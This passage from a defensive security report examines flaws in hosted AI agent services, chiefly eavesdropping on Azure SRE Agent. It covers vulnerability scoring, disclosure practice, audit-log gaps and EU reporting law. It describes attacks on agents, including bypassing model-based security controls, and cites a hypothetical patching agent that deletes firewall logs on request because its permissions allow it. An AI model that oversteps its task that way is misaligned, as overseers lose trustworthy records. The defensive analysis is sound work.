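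The newer version, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), does address this. It places how the attacker got the credentials, "e.g., free trial accounts", outside the scope of the property, so a free account with real privileges still counts as a privilege. However, accounts people create for themselves generally don't count if the attacker can grant themselves privileges during the attack. This exception probably covers the stranger, who created both the account and the directory it belonged to, although the stranger got into Harrow's agent because of the missing check, not because of a self-granted privilege.

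Version 4.0 describes an attacker without privileges as "unauthenticated", but the stranger had authenticated, so a literal reader of FIRST's text could still choose "Low". CERT/CC's *Privileges Required*, a page from a US vulnerability coordination centre that shows the old and new wordings together, instead uses "unauthorized" in both.

Piet's account on the app-building service was also free, but "Low" fits it better because the account gave him projects of his own. CVSS measures the rights an attacker starts with. It doesn't measure how many people could have obtained those rights, which probably matters more for a hosted service with open sign-up.

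### Two different scores of 7.5

A base score isn't supposed to change over time. FIRST provides a second, temporal score that adjusts it for the state of attacks and repairs, and Microsoft filled in those values as well. It listed exploit code as unproven (0.91), an official fix as available (0.95) and the report as confirmed (1):

8.6 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 7.435, which rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft's temporal score happens to equal the NVD's base score. STAR Labs lists the base and temporal scores as 7.5 each, but they can't come from the same calculation, because a base score of 7.5 would give a temporal score of 6.5. The page most likely combines the NVD's base score with Microsoft's temporal score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector, a line of abbreviations that records each scoring choice, and readers can use it to resolve this kind of confusion quickly.

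The adjustment for a fix also works poorly for hosted services. A 5% reduction makes some sense for software that customers patch themselves, because many won't have installed the patch yet. But when Microsoft repaired its own gateway, attackers could no longer use the flaw against anyone.

### Three flaws, three vectors

The August flaw in Azure SRE Agent, a missing authorisation check, scored 9.9 according to Lutra Security. The flaw in Amazon's Security Agent plugin, which could upload a customer's code to someone else's storage, scored 5.9 according to OffSeq. The sub-scores below come from the published vectors.

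| Property | Azure, April (CVE-2026-32173) | Azure, August (CVE-2026-62830) | AWS plugin (CVE-2026-87912) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | High |
| Privileges required | None | Low | None |
| User interaction | None | None | Required |
| Scope | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High | High | High |
| Integrity loss | None | High | Low |
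| Availability loss | None | High | None |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.11 | 1.62 |
| Impact | 3.99 | 6.05 | 4.22 |
| Base score | 8.6 | 9.9 | 5.9 |

The August flaw's higher impact outweighs its lower exploitability. Its vector also supports the earlier guess about what Microsoft meant by an "authorized" attacker. Microsoft treated a free account as no privilege in April, so "Low" privilege in August presumably means more than a free account.

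The AWS plugin's flaw has a slightly higher impact score than the April flaw, but its total is low because an attack required a free bucket name and a customer who ran a scan, neither of which the attacker could control. With low complexity and no user interaction, the same flaw would have scored 8.2. The "high" complexity rating seems fair across all of AWS's customers, but less so for a customer whose bucket name an outsider had already registered, since the outsider had then done the difficult part of the attack.

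### Labels, forecasts and decisions

STAR Labs lists the April flaw as "High" under CVSS and "Critical" under Microsoft's separate severity scale. The NVD's table of severity ratings classes CVSS scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as High and scores of 9.0 and above as Critical, so no published CVSS score makes the April flaw critical. PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent (CVE-2026-32173)* calls it a critical flaw "rated CVSS 8.6", which is accurate only if "critical" is read as Microsoft's rating.

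The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. For the April flaw, the tracking site Exploit Intel shows 0.06%, and STAR Labs shows 0.91% as of 25 July, which is higher than the forecast for about 56% of flaws. Microsoft had listed an official fix since April, so by July the real probability must have been close to zero. *FORGE* (2026) explains that EPSS relies on data about the CVE entry, such as its age, vendor, weakness type and number of references. New articles about the flaw could therefore raise the forecast without making Microsoft's gateway exploitable again.

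Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to turn an organisation's answers to a few questions into a recommended action instead of a numerical score. For the April flaw, CISA recorded that there was no known exploitation, that attacks could be automated, and that the technical impact was partial. It did not record a recommended action. SSVC usually helps organisations decide how soon to patch, but customers could not make that decision for this flaw.

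These systems often disagree because they measure different things. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 132,000 CVSS-scored flaws and 270,000 EPSS records that found no clear correlation between severity and likelihood of exploitation. It also summarises a comparison of four systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products, in which CVSS and SSVC gave too many flaws a high priority while EPSS flagged very few. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) also compares CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and Microsoft's Exploitability Index, using flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates.

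In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) compared EPSS and CVSS as ways to choose which flaws to deal with when a company can handle only 5% of new ones. Of the 40 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 that counted as exploited, EPSS caught 16 and CVSS caught 5. In the first quarter of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but a different way of breaking ties could reverse that order. Ties are a serious problem for CVSS. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS scored exactly 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule decided most of the list. A cutoff at 9.8 would include the August flaw and exclude the April one on any of its four possible scores.

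### What the base score leaves out

Microsoft and the NVD both recorded no loss of integrity for the April flaw, although it exposed deployment credentials in the researchers' test. This follows FIRST's guidance, which limits impact to a reasonable final outcome that the scorer is confident an attacker can achieve. An attacker was certain to be able to read the stream, but whether it contained a useful credential depended on what the agent was doing at the time.

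Suppose the scorer did count the use of that credential as a high loss of integrity in the customer's web application. Under Microsoft's choice of Scope, impact would rise to 5.76 and the base score would reach the maximum:

1.08 × (3.887 + 5.758) = 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10

Even a low integrity loss would give 9.3. These figures show how much the score depends on how far the scorer follows the consequences, though neither is the correct score for the April flaw. Stopping at the first leaked secret seems too early for an agent that reads infrastructure settings all day.

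CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how hard an attack is to detect, so a flaw gets the same base score whether or not intruders leave a trail. Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent · CVE-2026-32173* describes outsiders who could "silently eavesdrop" on the agent's work. Without a clear trail showing which passwords an intruder saw, the customer may have to replace every password the agent ever printed.

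An older risk-rating method from OWASP does account for whether a victim could trace an attacker's actions to a person. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated threats to systems built on language models with both this method and CVSS. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating, and it labelled six threats critical while CVSS labelled none. Traceability alone can't explain the difference, because OWASP's method also factors in the attacker's motive and has finer gradations of harm.

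FIRST's *User Guide* for CVSS version 3.1 acknowledges concerns that people use the base score as a full measure of risk, and recommends a comprehensive assessment that also considers exposure and threat. CVSS also doesn't count affected customers, so a flaw that exposed one agent could score the same as one that exposed every agent on a platform.

### Scoring schemes for agents

CVSS 4.0 replaces Scope with separate confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent" systems that the flaw affects. SecurityWeek's *FIRST Releases CVSS 4.0 Vuln Scoring Standard* reports that one aim was to remove ambiguity about downstream harm. For the April flaw, a scorer could rate the leaked activity record under the agent service and the leaked deployment credentials under Harrow's web application. This is much clearer than a single Scope setting, but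 the scorer still has to decide where one system ends and how far the attacker would plausibly get.

In version 4.0, it also now counts as a loss of integrity when a user can deny having taken a critical action, for example because of insufficient logging. This rule is a better fit for an agent that deletes a server without recording it than for a stranger who only reads. Version 4.0 also has optional "supplemental" properties, such as whether an attack can be automated, but these never change the score.

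Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still lists the version 4.0 scores for the April and August flaws as pending. This also delays scoring under the best-known scheme for agents, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which accepts only version 4.0 scores as its starting point.

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. AIVSS starts from the idea that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. An assessor rates ten of them, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and the ability to change identity, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The total determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the scheme adds back:

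Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration, and 0.5 for one with no known exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

In one OWASP example, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and goes on using them. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7, and the agent's abilities total 8. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01, which raises the score to 9.7. In another example, several agents fail to log their work properly, so nobody can reconstruct an incident. CVSS gives this only 5.3, and AIVSS raises it to 8.3 in an attempt to account for what an investigator loses when the records are missing.

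AIVSS still doesn't account for an attacker who only reads the agent's activity. Its closest factor, "opacity", measures how hard it is for people to trace what the agent did and why. An agent with complete logs scores zero for opacity, which lowers its AIVSS score. For a flaw that exposes the activity record, this is backwards, because better logs give an eavesdropper more to read.

The formula also narrows the range of scores. OWASP's ten examples start between 2.1 and 9.4 and end between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven of them are rated Critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so all seven have the same priority, and a team that can work on only two gets little help choosing them. Strong protection can lower the final score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor". This happens because the 0.67 mitigation factor applies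 to the whole total. The leftover-credentials example would fall from 9.7 to 6.5, below its CVSS score of 8.7. OWASP describes that factor as provisional and plans to adjust it with data from real deployments.

The severity score also depends on the version of AIVSS used. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with a score for the agent's abilities. This lowered one threat's score from 8.9 under CVSS to 6.3. Version 0.8 adds to the CVSS score instead, so the same threat would have scored above 8.9 before any reduction for protection.

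Critics fairly complain that plain CVSS wasn't designed for AI agents. *CORTEX* (2025) faults it for having no adjustments for risks specific to AI, and Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, makes the same point about methods based on CVE entries generally. CVSS described quite well how to exploit the April flaw, which was an ordinary missing check, but it couldn't express the value of what the agent had read. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC-style decision tree for agents, which may suit that problem better than another numeric score. A tree could include a step where the customer replaces a credential if the exposed record contained a working one, or if nobody knows whether it did.

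## Disclosure, and how customers learn what was read

Customers did not have to install anything to fix the April flaw in Azure SRE Agent. But a company like Harrow Furniture still needed to know whether a stranger had seen its database password, and Microsoft's notice did little to help it find out.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and it has no single official procedure. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list its usual elements, such as a good-quality report, expected response times, an agreed publication date and a public advisory. Most policies also set an embargo, a period when nobody publishes the flaw while the maker works on a fix.

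In *Vulnerability Reporting*, AWS asks researchers to report a possible flaw within 72 hours, take no more data than they need to demonstrate it, and stop as soon as they come across users' data. AWS promises a personal reply within 24 hours and monthly updates after that. It tries to reproduce the flaw, then sends the researcher its findings and a plan to fix it. AWS prefers to publish at the same time as the researcher.

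In practice the steps can take much longer than one would expect from the policies. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives a timeline of one case. In August 2025, Datadog noticed that customers' logs were missing some changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for companies to build their own agents. It told Microsoft on 2 September. Microsoft replied the next day, reproduced the problem on 15 September and rated it "Important" on 23 September. Datadog then sent Microsoft a draft of its article.

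In October Datadog confirmed that the four missing types of log entry now appeared. In November it found that two had become unreliable again. Microsoft worked on a further fix, but on 2 March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the remaining problem. Datadog published without an agreement eight days later, six months after its first report.

An embargo can also last longer when the first fix proves incomplete. Tenable (2025) reported a flaw in a Google agent product in June 2025. In late July, Google told Tenable that it had fixed the flaw but that attackers might still be able to bypass the fix. Tenable agreed to delay publication while Google worked on the problem.

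### When only the provider can install the repair

Once a flaw in software that customers run themselves is made public, attackers start looking for customers who haven't yet installed the fix. A scanner was searching for PraisonAI, the agent framework with authentication switched off, less than four hours after its advisory appeared on GitHub. An embargo lets the maker have a fix ready before the flaw is made public.

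A provider of a hosted service can fix a flaw before it becomes public. Once Microsoft had repaired its gateway, even a complete description of the flaw couldn't help an attacker connect to Harrow's agent. The repair removed the main reason for withholding details and changed the main reason for publishing them.

Repairing the gateway doesn't change Harrow's database password. If a stranger copied the password from the live stream in February, it would still work in May unless Harrow had replaced it. The notice therefore needs to include the kind of data the flaw exposed and the exposure window, the period during which someone could have used the flaw, so that Harrow can find the secrets the stranger could have copied.

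With those two facts, Harrow could search the audit log and stored threads for every password, key or connection string that the agent printed during the exposure window. The list would almost certainly include secrets that no stranger saw, because a stranger would have seen only what appeared while they were connected. But it would err on the side of caution, and it would be much shorter than a list of every secret the company owns. Without the dates, Harrow would have to search everything since it first switched the agent on.

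### The dates of CVE-2026-32173

Microsoft's CVE record and the press coverage give most of the public chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Azure SRE Agent went on general release, and Microsoft reserved the CVE number |
| 2 April | Microsoft published its advisory and the CVE record, with the flaw already fixed |
| 3 April | CISA added its note listing exploitation as "none" |
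| 20 April | Enclave AI published Tsarimi's account |
| 21 April | The first press report appeared |
| 12 May | Microsoft last updated the record |

PointGuard AI dates both Microsoft's and Enclave's disclosures to 20 April, but Microsoft had published its record 18 days earlier. During those 18 days, customers had only Microsoft's title and one-sentence description. They could tell that the flaw disclosed information, but not that the information included the agent's commands and their output as they appeared.

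The record links only to Microsoft's advisory, and Microsoft didn't add a link to Enclave's post when it updated the record in May. The CVE Program asks organisations that issue CVE numbers to keep their advisories available for the long term, for example through the Internet Archive. That request doesn't apply to researchers' blogs, so Enclave's post, the most useful account of what leaked, could disappear.

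The dates that Enclave and Microsoft published don't show when Enclave reported the flaw or when Microsoft fixed it. The reserved CVE number suggests that Microsoft knew of the flaw by 10 March, although organisations can also reserve numbers before they have a flaw to assign them to. The fix was complete by 2 April, when Microsoft wrote in its advisory that it had "already" fully mitigated the flaw, according to GCVE's copy, *MSRC_CVE-2026-32173* (2026).

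Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) reports that Enclave advised organisations that had used the agent during its preview, before general release, to treat that period as potentially exposed. Enclave may have singled out the preview because Microsoft fixed the flaw at about the time of the launch. That would fit the reserved number, but it's only an inference, and a cautious customer would assume that the exposure lasted until 2 April.

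It's also unclear whether Microsoft contacted customers directly. Its advisory doesn't mention any direct notices, and the company didn't immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. Companies can notify customers directly about this kind of flaw, as ServiceNow did when it emailed its customers about BodySnatcher, the flaw in its chatbot.

### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE number

For years, a flaw like this one wouldn't have qualified for the public CVE catalogue, whose numbers companies use to track flaws. *CVE and Cloud Services, Part 1* (Seifried and Chin, 2018) describes a rule that reserved CVE numbers for products that customers controlled or could install. The rule made sense when companies ran most of their own software, but it left flaws in cloud services without a standard place for details such as workarounds and affected versions.

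In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. It acknowledged that cloud providers had generally not disclosed such flaws after fixing them. It pointed to new CVE rules, which took effect that August according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. Under these rules, an organisation should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires someone else to act or assess the risk. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy for critical flaws later that year, according to Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

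Amazon's policy has a lower severity threshold but more conditions. Amazon issues a CVE number for a flaw with a CVSS score of at least 4.0 if customers need to act or assess the possible impact, or if the flaw will or might become public. The last condition should cover most flaws that outside researchers find, because researchers usually want to publish.

The current CVE rules, in force since 25 August 2026, keep the 2024 test. They also forbid organisations from refusing a CVE number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. But they still only recommend disclosure. The CVE Program tells organisations not to assign numbers to flaws they don't intend to make public, unless someone else has disclosed them or is likely to. A provider can therefore find a flaw itself, fix it and keep it secret without breaking any mandatory rule.

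Google's disclosure of flaws in Dialogflow CX has been uneven. The Hacker News reports that Google assigned no CVE number to Rogue Agent, the flaw that let one chatbot's editor take over others in the same project. Google did assign one to an older flaw that let an agent's developer gain powers over the wider project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) rates the older flaw High, while Varonis calls Rogue Agent critical, so severity doesn't obviously explain the difference. Google fixed the older flaw in February 2025, but its CVE entry didn't appear until December. By then, many customers would have deleted their logs from before the fix.

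Once a flaw is public, customers and researchers can challenge the lack of a CVE number. If the provider refuses to assign one or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation higher up in the CVE programme has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must have someone else assign the number.

### A bulletin without the dates

AWS disclosed a flaw in its AgentCore platform on 4 August 2026. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user could run an agent's tools without going through the model or the security controls that depend on it. The user could reach only tools the customer had already connected to that agent. AWS had fixed the flaw on its own servers by 31 July.

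AWS's disclosure is quick and fairly clear, and it says when the exposure ended, which Microsoft's April advisory did not. But it doesn't say when the exposure began or whether AWS looked for past use. That might reasonably satisfy a customer whose agent could only check delivery dates, but a customer whose agent could read personnel files would want to know whether someone had made it do so.

The customer might be able to find out from its own logs, if they recorded both model calls and tool calls. A tool call with no model call before it would be suspicious. AWS doesn't suggest this check, and lists "None required" under workarounds. It labels the bulletin "Important (requires attention)" but doesn't specify what needs attention.

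Much of this confusion comes from what providers mean by "no action". Microsoft's April advisory reads "no customer action to resolve", which is true because customers couldn't repair the gateway, but they may still have had something to do afterwards. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* use similar wording for a critical 2026 flaw that could have let an attacker take over other customers' code repositories. A customer might still want to check that its code was unchanged.

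A tag in Microsoft's CVE record for the April flaw adds to the problem. CVE rules require the tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", when every affected product exists only as a hosted service. It describes where the product runs, but Microsoft and Google both present it as a sign that customers needn't act. Microsoft also lets customers filter its list of flaws by whether action is required, so a busy security team could hide the notices that should prompt it to replace passwords.

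### Evidence of access

Harrow's audit log could contain every command its agent ran on the night of the outage and still not show whether anyone else was watching. To learn who read the agent's activity, Harrow needs evidence of access, which is a reliable record of who connected to a service, when, and what they received.

Tsarimi reported that customers had no such trace for the April flaw. Network World quotes Tsarimi as saying they had "no way to detect it" and no way to investigate afterwards. Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial company SIX Group, told the publication that customers need logs showing who connected, which threads they opened, which commands ran and what output came back. Hagenah also wants customers to be able to export these logs to their own monitoring systems.

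Microsoft may have had better evidence than its customers. If its gateway stored the tenant number from each caller's token, Microsoft could have searched for callers whose tenant didn't match the agent's owner. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as "Exploited: No" without indicating whether anyone ran this search.

Google's logs for Dialogflow CX did not record the replacement of the shared program, but they could record the earlier playbook edit and any errors the malicious code caused. Varonis therefore recommends looking for playbook edits by unusual users, from unusual addresses or at unusual times. It also suggests checking the current code in each playbook, in case an attacker failed to remove malicious code.

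Customers could make these checks only if they still had the logs. Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025 and published it on 7 July 2026. On that day, a company that kept its logs for 90 days could look back only to 8 April, and had lost more than four months of records from after Google learned of the flaw. A private warning to keep the logs would have helped, even if it gave no details.

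### When the log itself is wrong

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, left gaps in the audit logs that companies rely on as evidence, though it exposed no data to outsiders. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Copilot could summarise a file for a user without logging that it had opened the file. This happened when Copilot's answer left out the usual link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed, but it could also happen by accident. Pistachio's researcher came across it while testing a product that depended on the log.

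The researcher reported the flaw in July 2025, and later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft scheduled the full repair for 17 August. Microsoft first refused to assign a CVE number, saying customers had nothing to install. When the researcher pointed out that this wasn't its policy, Microsoft explained that it had rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Critical". On 14 August it told the researcher it had no plans to notify customers.

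Microsoft's second answer followed its policy, as Pistachio concedes, but the case shows why severity is a poor test for whether to tell customers. A missing log entry exposes no data by itself, so it is unlikely to receive the highest severity rating. Yet some companies have to prove who has opened a medical file, and others use audit logs as evidence in court. These companies would need to know that logs from before August 2025 were unreliable, and only they could judge how much that mattered.

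Datadog's case is more worrying in one respect, because the missing log entries concerned the controls on an agent. Someone with permission to edit a Copilot Studio agent could remove its login requirement, switch off the recording of its conversations and publish the result without any of these changes appearing in the customer's log. Outsiders could then have questioned the agent without leaving a record of their conversations, since Microsoft's general log of Copilot use covered only people who had logged in. Datadog demonstrated these gaps but doesn't report that anyone exploited them.

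Both companies found the gaps by taking an action that should have been logged and then checking the logs for it. Customers can run the same check, and Datadog's later tests suggest they should run it more than once.

### How much "not exploited" is worth

When a provider finds no sign that anyone used a flaw, the value of that finding depends on how likely a search was to reveal an attack. Suppose Harrow thinks there is a 10% chance that someone watched its agent. Let *p* be that chance and *d* the chance that the available records would reveal a watcher. If a search finds nothing, and innocent connections never look like attacks, the remaining chance is:

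p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With good connection logs, *d* might be 0.9, and the chance falls from 10% to 1.1%. If the records would reveal a watcher only 5% of the time, *d* is 0.05 and the chance falls only to 9.5%. With no records, *d* is 0 and the chance stays at 10%.

The 10% starting figure is invented and probably too high for the April flaw. Microsoft listed the flaw as not publicly disclosed before its advisory, so an attacker would have had to find it independently, and the product had only just left preview. These are decent reasons to think that few customers, if any, had an eavesdropper. The "Exploited: No" entry adds little further evidence unless Microsoft searched records that would have shown eavesdropping.

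Providers also phrase their findings differently. A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" from Rogue Agent. A September 2025 entry in Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* on Looker Studio, its data-reporting tool, says that Google "found no evidence of exploitation". The second wording suggests that someone looked for evidence, but neither specifies which records Google examined or how far back they went. Either statement would be far more useful to customers with that information.

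### Should providers publish flaws they have already fixed?

One argument against publishing is that it takes up customers' time. Security teams already receive more notices than they can handle, and reading about a flaw that no longer exists leaves them less time for current ones. Microsoft accepts that some customers don't want to spend time on these entries. If neither the provider nor the customer can establish what an attacker read, a notice may also alarm customers without helping them decide what to do.

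Publishing a flaw may also help attackers. They can't use it once it's repaired, but they can look for the same mistake in the provider's other products or in a competitor's. Providers have a commercial reason to stay quiet too, since a company that publishes every flaw may look less secure than one that hides them.

The strongest reason to publish is that customers know things the provider doesn't. Microsoft can't easily tell which line of an agent's output was a valid password, which systems that password opens or whether Harrow has since replaced it. Eight Microsoft cloud flaws from May 2026 required no action from customers, but Security Point Break (2026) argues that customers still have to live with whatever data a flaw exposed and with the damage the next flaw in the same service could do. A customer who sees repeated flaws in one service can at least reduce what that service can reach.

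Publishing flaws also lets outsiders see when a new one is part of a pattern. People could connect the April flaw with Microsoft's earlier multi-tenant mistakes only because Wiz and Bernard had published their findings.

Most objections to publishing can be met by publishing carefully. Filters can handle the volume of notices if they distinguish flaws that leave customers with nothing to install from those that leave them with nothing to check. The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding technical detail, but not the exposure window or the type of data, which would help them very little. A provider should notify customers whenever someone else could have read their data or a log they rely on was wrong, regardless of the flaw's severity. The second half of the CVE test, whether anyone else needs to assess the risk, already supports this approach and would have covered the Copilot flaw.

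A CVE number alone does little to inform customers. The April flaw had one, along with a score, a weakness type and a tag, but customers still had to get the important details from the researcher. When the affected customers can be identified, a direct message with the dates would be more useful than a public entry they may never see.

### Who has to tell whom by law

Three EU laws could require someone to report a flaw in a hosted service, but they mostly cover breaches and attacks rather than flaws that someone merely could have exploited.

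| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company responsible for the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the regulator |
| NIS2, the directive on network and information security | Cloud providers and many other important businesses | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
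| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |

Under the GDPR, Harrow would usually be the "controller" of its shoppers' data, because it decides why and how to use the data. The agent's provider would be the "processor", handling the data on Harrow's behalf. A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. Harrow must then judge the risk, notify its regulator if necessary, and tell the affected people if the risk to them is high. This division makes sense because Harrow knows whose addresses were in its logs.

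But the GDPR counts a security failure as a breach only if it led to something, such as unauthorised access to personal data. Tsarimi watched an agent in Enclave's own test environment, which probably doesn't qualify. The researcher who opened other people's Lovable projects and found their dates of birth did gain unauthorised access to real people's data, even if the researcher meant well.

NIS2 covers cloud providers directly. They must report significant incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, notify any customers an incident is likely to harm. An incident can be significant because of the damage it could cause, even if none has happened yet. But an incident must have compromised a service or its data, so a flaw that nobody exploited does not count as one.

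The newest reporting duty is in the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents through a single online platform, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for the final report on a vulnerability. The 14 days start when a fix is available.

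The Act applies to hardware and software products. It covers a hosted service only if a product's maker designed the service and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A service that customers use entirely through a web page, as Harrow uses Azure SRE Agent, probably falls under NIS2 instead. The Act is more likely to cover Amazon's Security Agent plugin, because customers install it. If it does, the service behind the plugin might count as part of the product.

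These reports go to authorities first. The European Commission notes that a national response team may, in exceptional cases, delay sharing a report with other countries' teams for security reasons. The Act separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users, so customers shouldn't have to rely on the authorities to tell them.

All three laws leave a gap when there is no evidence of access. The Cyber Resilience Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it. A provider that keeps poor connection records is less likely to find such evidence, and so less likely to have anything to report. Under the GDPR, companies should have measures for quickly establishing whether a breach has occurred, which partly offsets this problem.

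Based on the public facts, Microsoft probably had no duty under these laws to tell customers about the April flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty hadn't begun, and nobody has reported a malicious listener or access to a real customer's data. Microsoft did publish a CVE record, but under its own policy it might not have done so if it had rated the flaw "Important".

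## Securing agents that hold infrastructure privileges

The April flaw in Azure SRE Agent arose because the gateway never compared two numbers. Web developers have left out similar checks for decades, but the omission may be more worrying in an agent service because agents gather data from many systems, put secrets and reasoning into one record, and can take actions.

### How an agent could make a flaw worse

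In their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom point out that an agentic system attracts attackers because it holds users' prompts, company documents and the keys for connected tools.

Ordinary software also collects data. Harrow Furniture's log store receives messages from every program the company runs, and an outsider who broke into it would get far more than the agent's record contains. But the agent copies lines from the logs, the app's settings and the source code into one thread, although Harrow may protect each of those with separate permissions. It also picks out the thirty lines that explain a fault from the thousands that don't, which saves an intruder the work of finding them.

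The second premise is stronger. A web app uses its database password without showing it to anyone, but once an agent has listed the app's settings, as Harrow's did, the password is text in a conversation. The agent's reasoning, recorded next to it, shows which system the password opens and often whether it works. The closest equivalent is a build log, which records the output of every command that automated build software runs. Many build systems mask known passwords in their logs for this reason. How far the premise holds depends on the agent's job, since a chatbot that looks up delivery dates has little in its record worth stealing.

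Whether an agent's ability to act increases the harm depends on the flaw. A stranger listening to Azure SRE Agent couldn't give it orders, so its power to restart servers didn't directly add to the damage. In the ServiceNow case, the agent accounted for most of the harm, and Costello considered the same impersonation minor without one. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its own permissions allow it. An ordinary patching program might have the same permissions, but nobody could get it to delete logs by asking. The agent's deletion would also appear in the audit trail under a trusted name.

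### The reply that these are old flaws

The flaws were a missing tenant check, a secret shared by every customer, a wrong rule about public projects and overly broad permissions. A sceptic can argue that they don't need a new kind of security because each has a well-known repair. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners partly agree, calling AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" that companies should manage within their existing security programmes. By contrast, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "the nature of security changed forever" once AI began taking actions.

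The sceptic is right about what causes these flaws. A provider that had carefully applied ordinary web security would have avoided the April flaw, and waiting for AI-specific tools would have been a mistake. The three premises, however, are about the consequences. The same missing check that exposes a shop's opening hours on one service can expose deployment credentials on another, and fixing the check doesn't revoke credentials that have already leaked. The extra harm comes from the agent's permissions and the contents of its record, so limiting either one reduces that harm.

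### Checks on the provider's side

A gateway that streams an agent's work has to check the caller's tenant and role, which Azure SRE Agent's gateway did not do, and confirm that the role covers the requested thread.

The gateway also has to keep checking users' roles after they connect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a service that evaluates permissions only at start-up leaves old approvals for an attacker to use, and they recommend deciding centrally whether to allow each request. That advice is hard to apply to a live stream, where the browser makes one request and then listens for hours. Suppose a contractor opens the agent's page at two o'clock and Harrow removes the contractor's role at three. The contractor can keep watching all afternoon unless the gateway repeats the role check at intervals or closes open streams when a role changes.

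The server should also choose the recipients of each event. An event with no named recipients should go to nobody, so that a programming mistake causes a blank page instead of a leak. Filtering in the browser doesn't prevent a leak, because the data has already left the server. Azure SRE Agent's server already rejects actions that a user's role doesn't cover, whatever buttons the page shows, and read access should be checked the same way.

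Microsoft says each Azure SRE Agent has its own sandbox, database and file storage, network proxy and managed identity. The April leak went through the gateway, which isn't on that list. Before promising isolation, a provider therefore has to trace every route by which the activity record leaves, including exports, notifications and support tools.

A log of who read each thread would give customers the evidence of access they lacked after the April flaw. It should include refused attempts, since repeated refusals from an unknown tenant are an early sign that someone is probing for access. The log needs little protection beyond the usual if it lists thread numbers but not the threads' contents.

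### Taking secrets out of the record

Microsoft tells developers to keep passwords and tokens out of prompts, tool arguments and traces, and to redact personal data before it reaches any monitoring system. Grafana Labs' *PII and secrets redaction* describes filtering inside the customer's application before it exports any data, and on the server before each call to the language model. A filter that runs only before long-term storage would not have stopped the April flaw from exposing data, because a stranger was reading the stream before anything reached storage.

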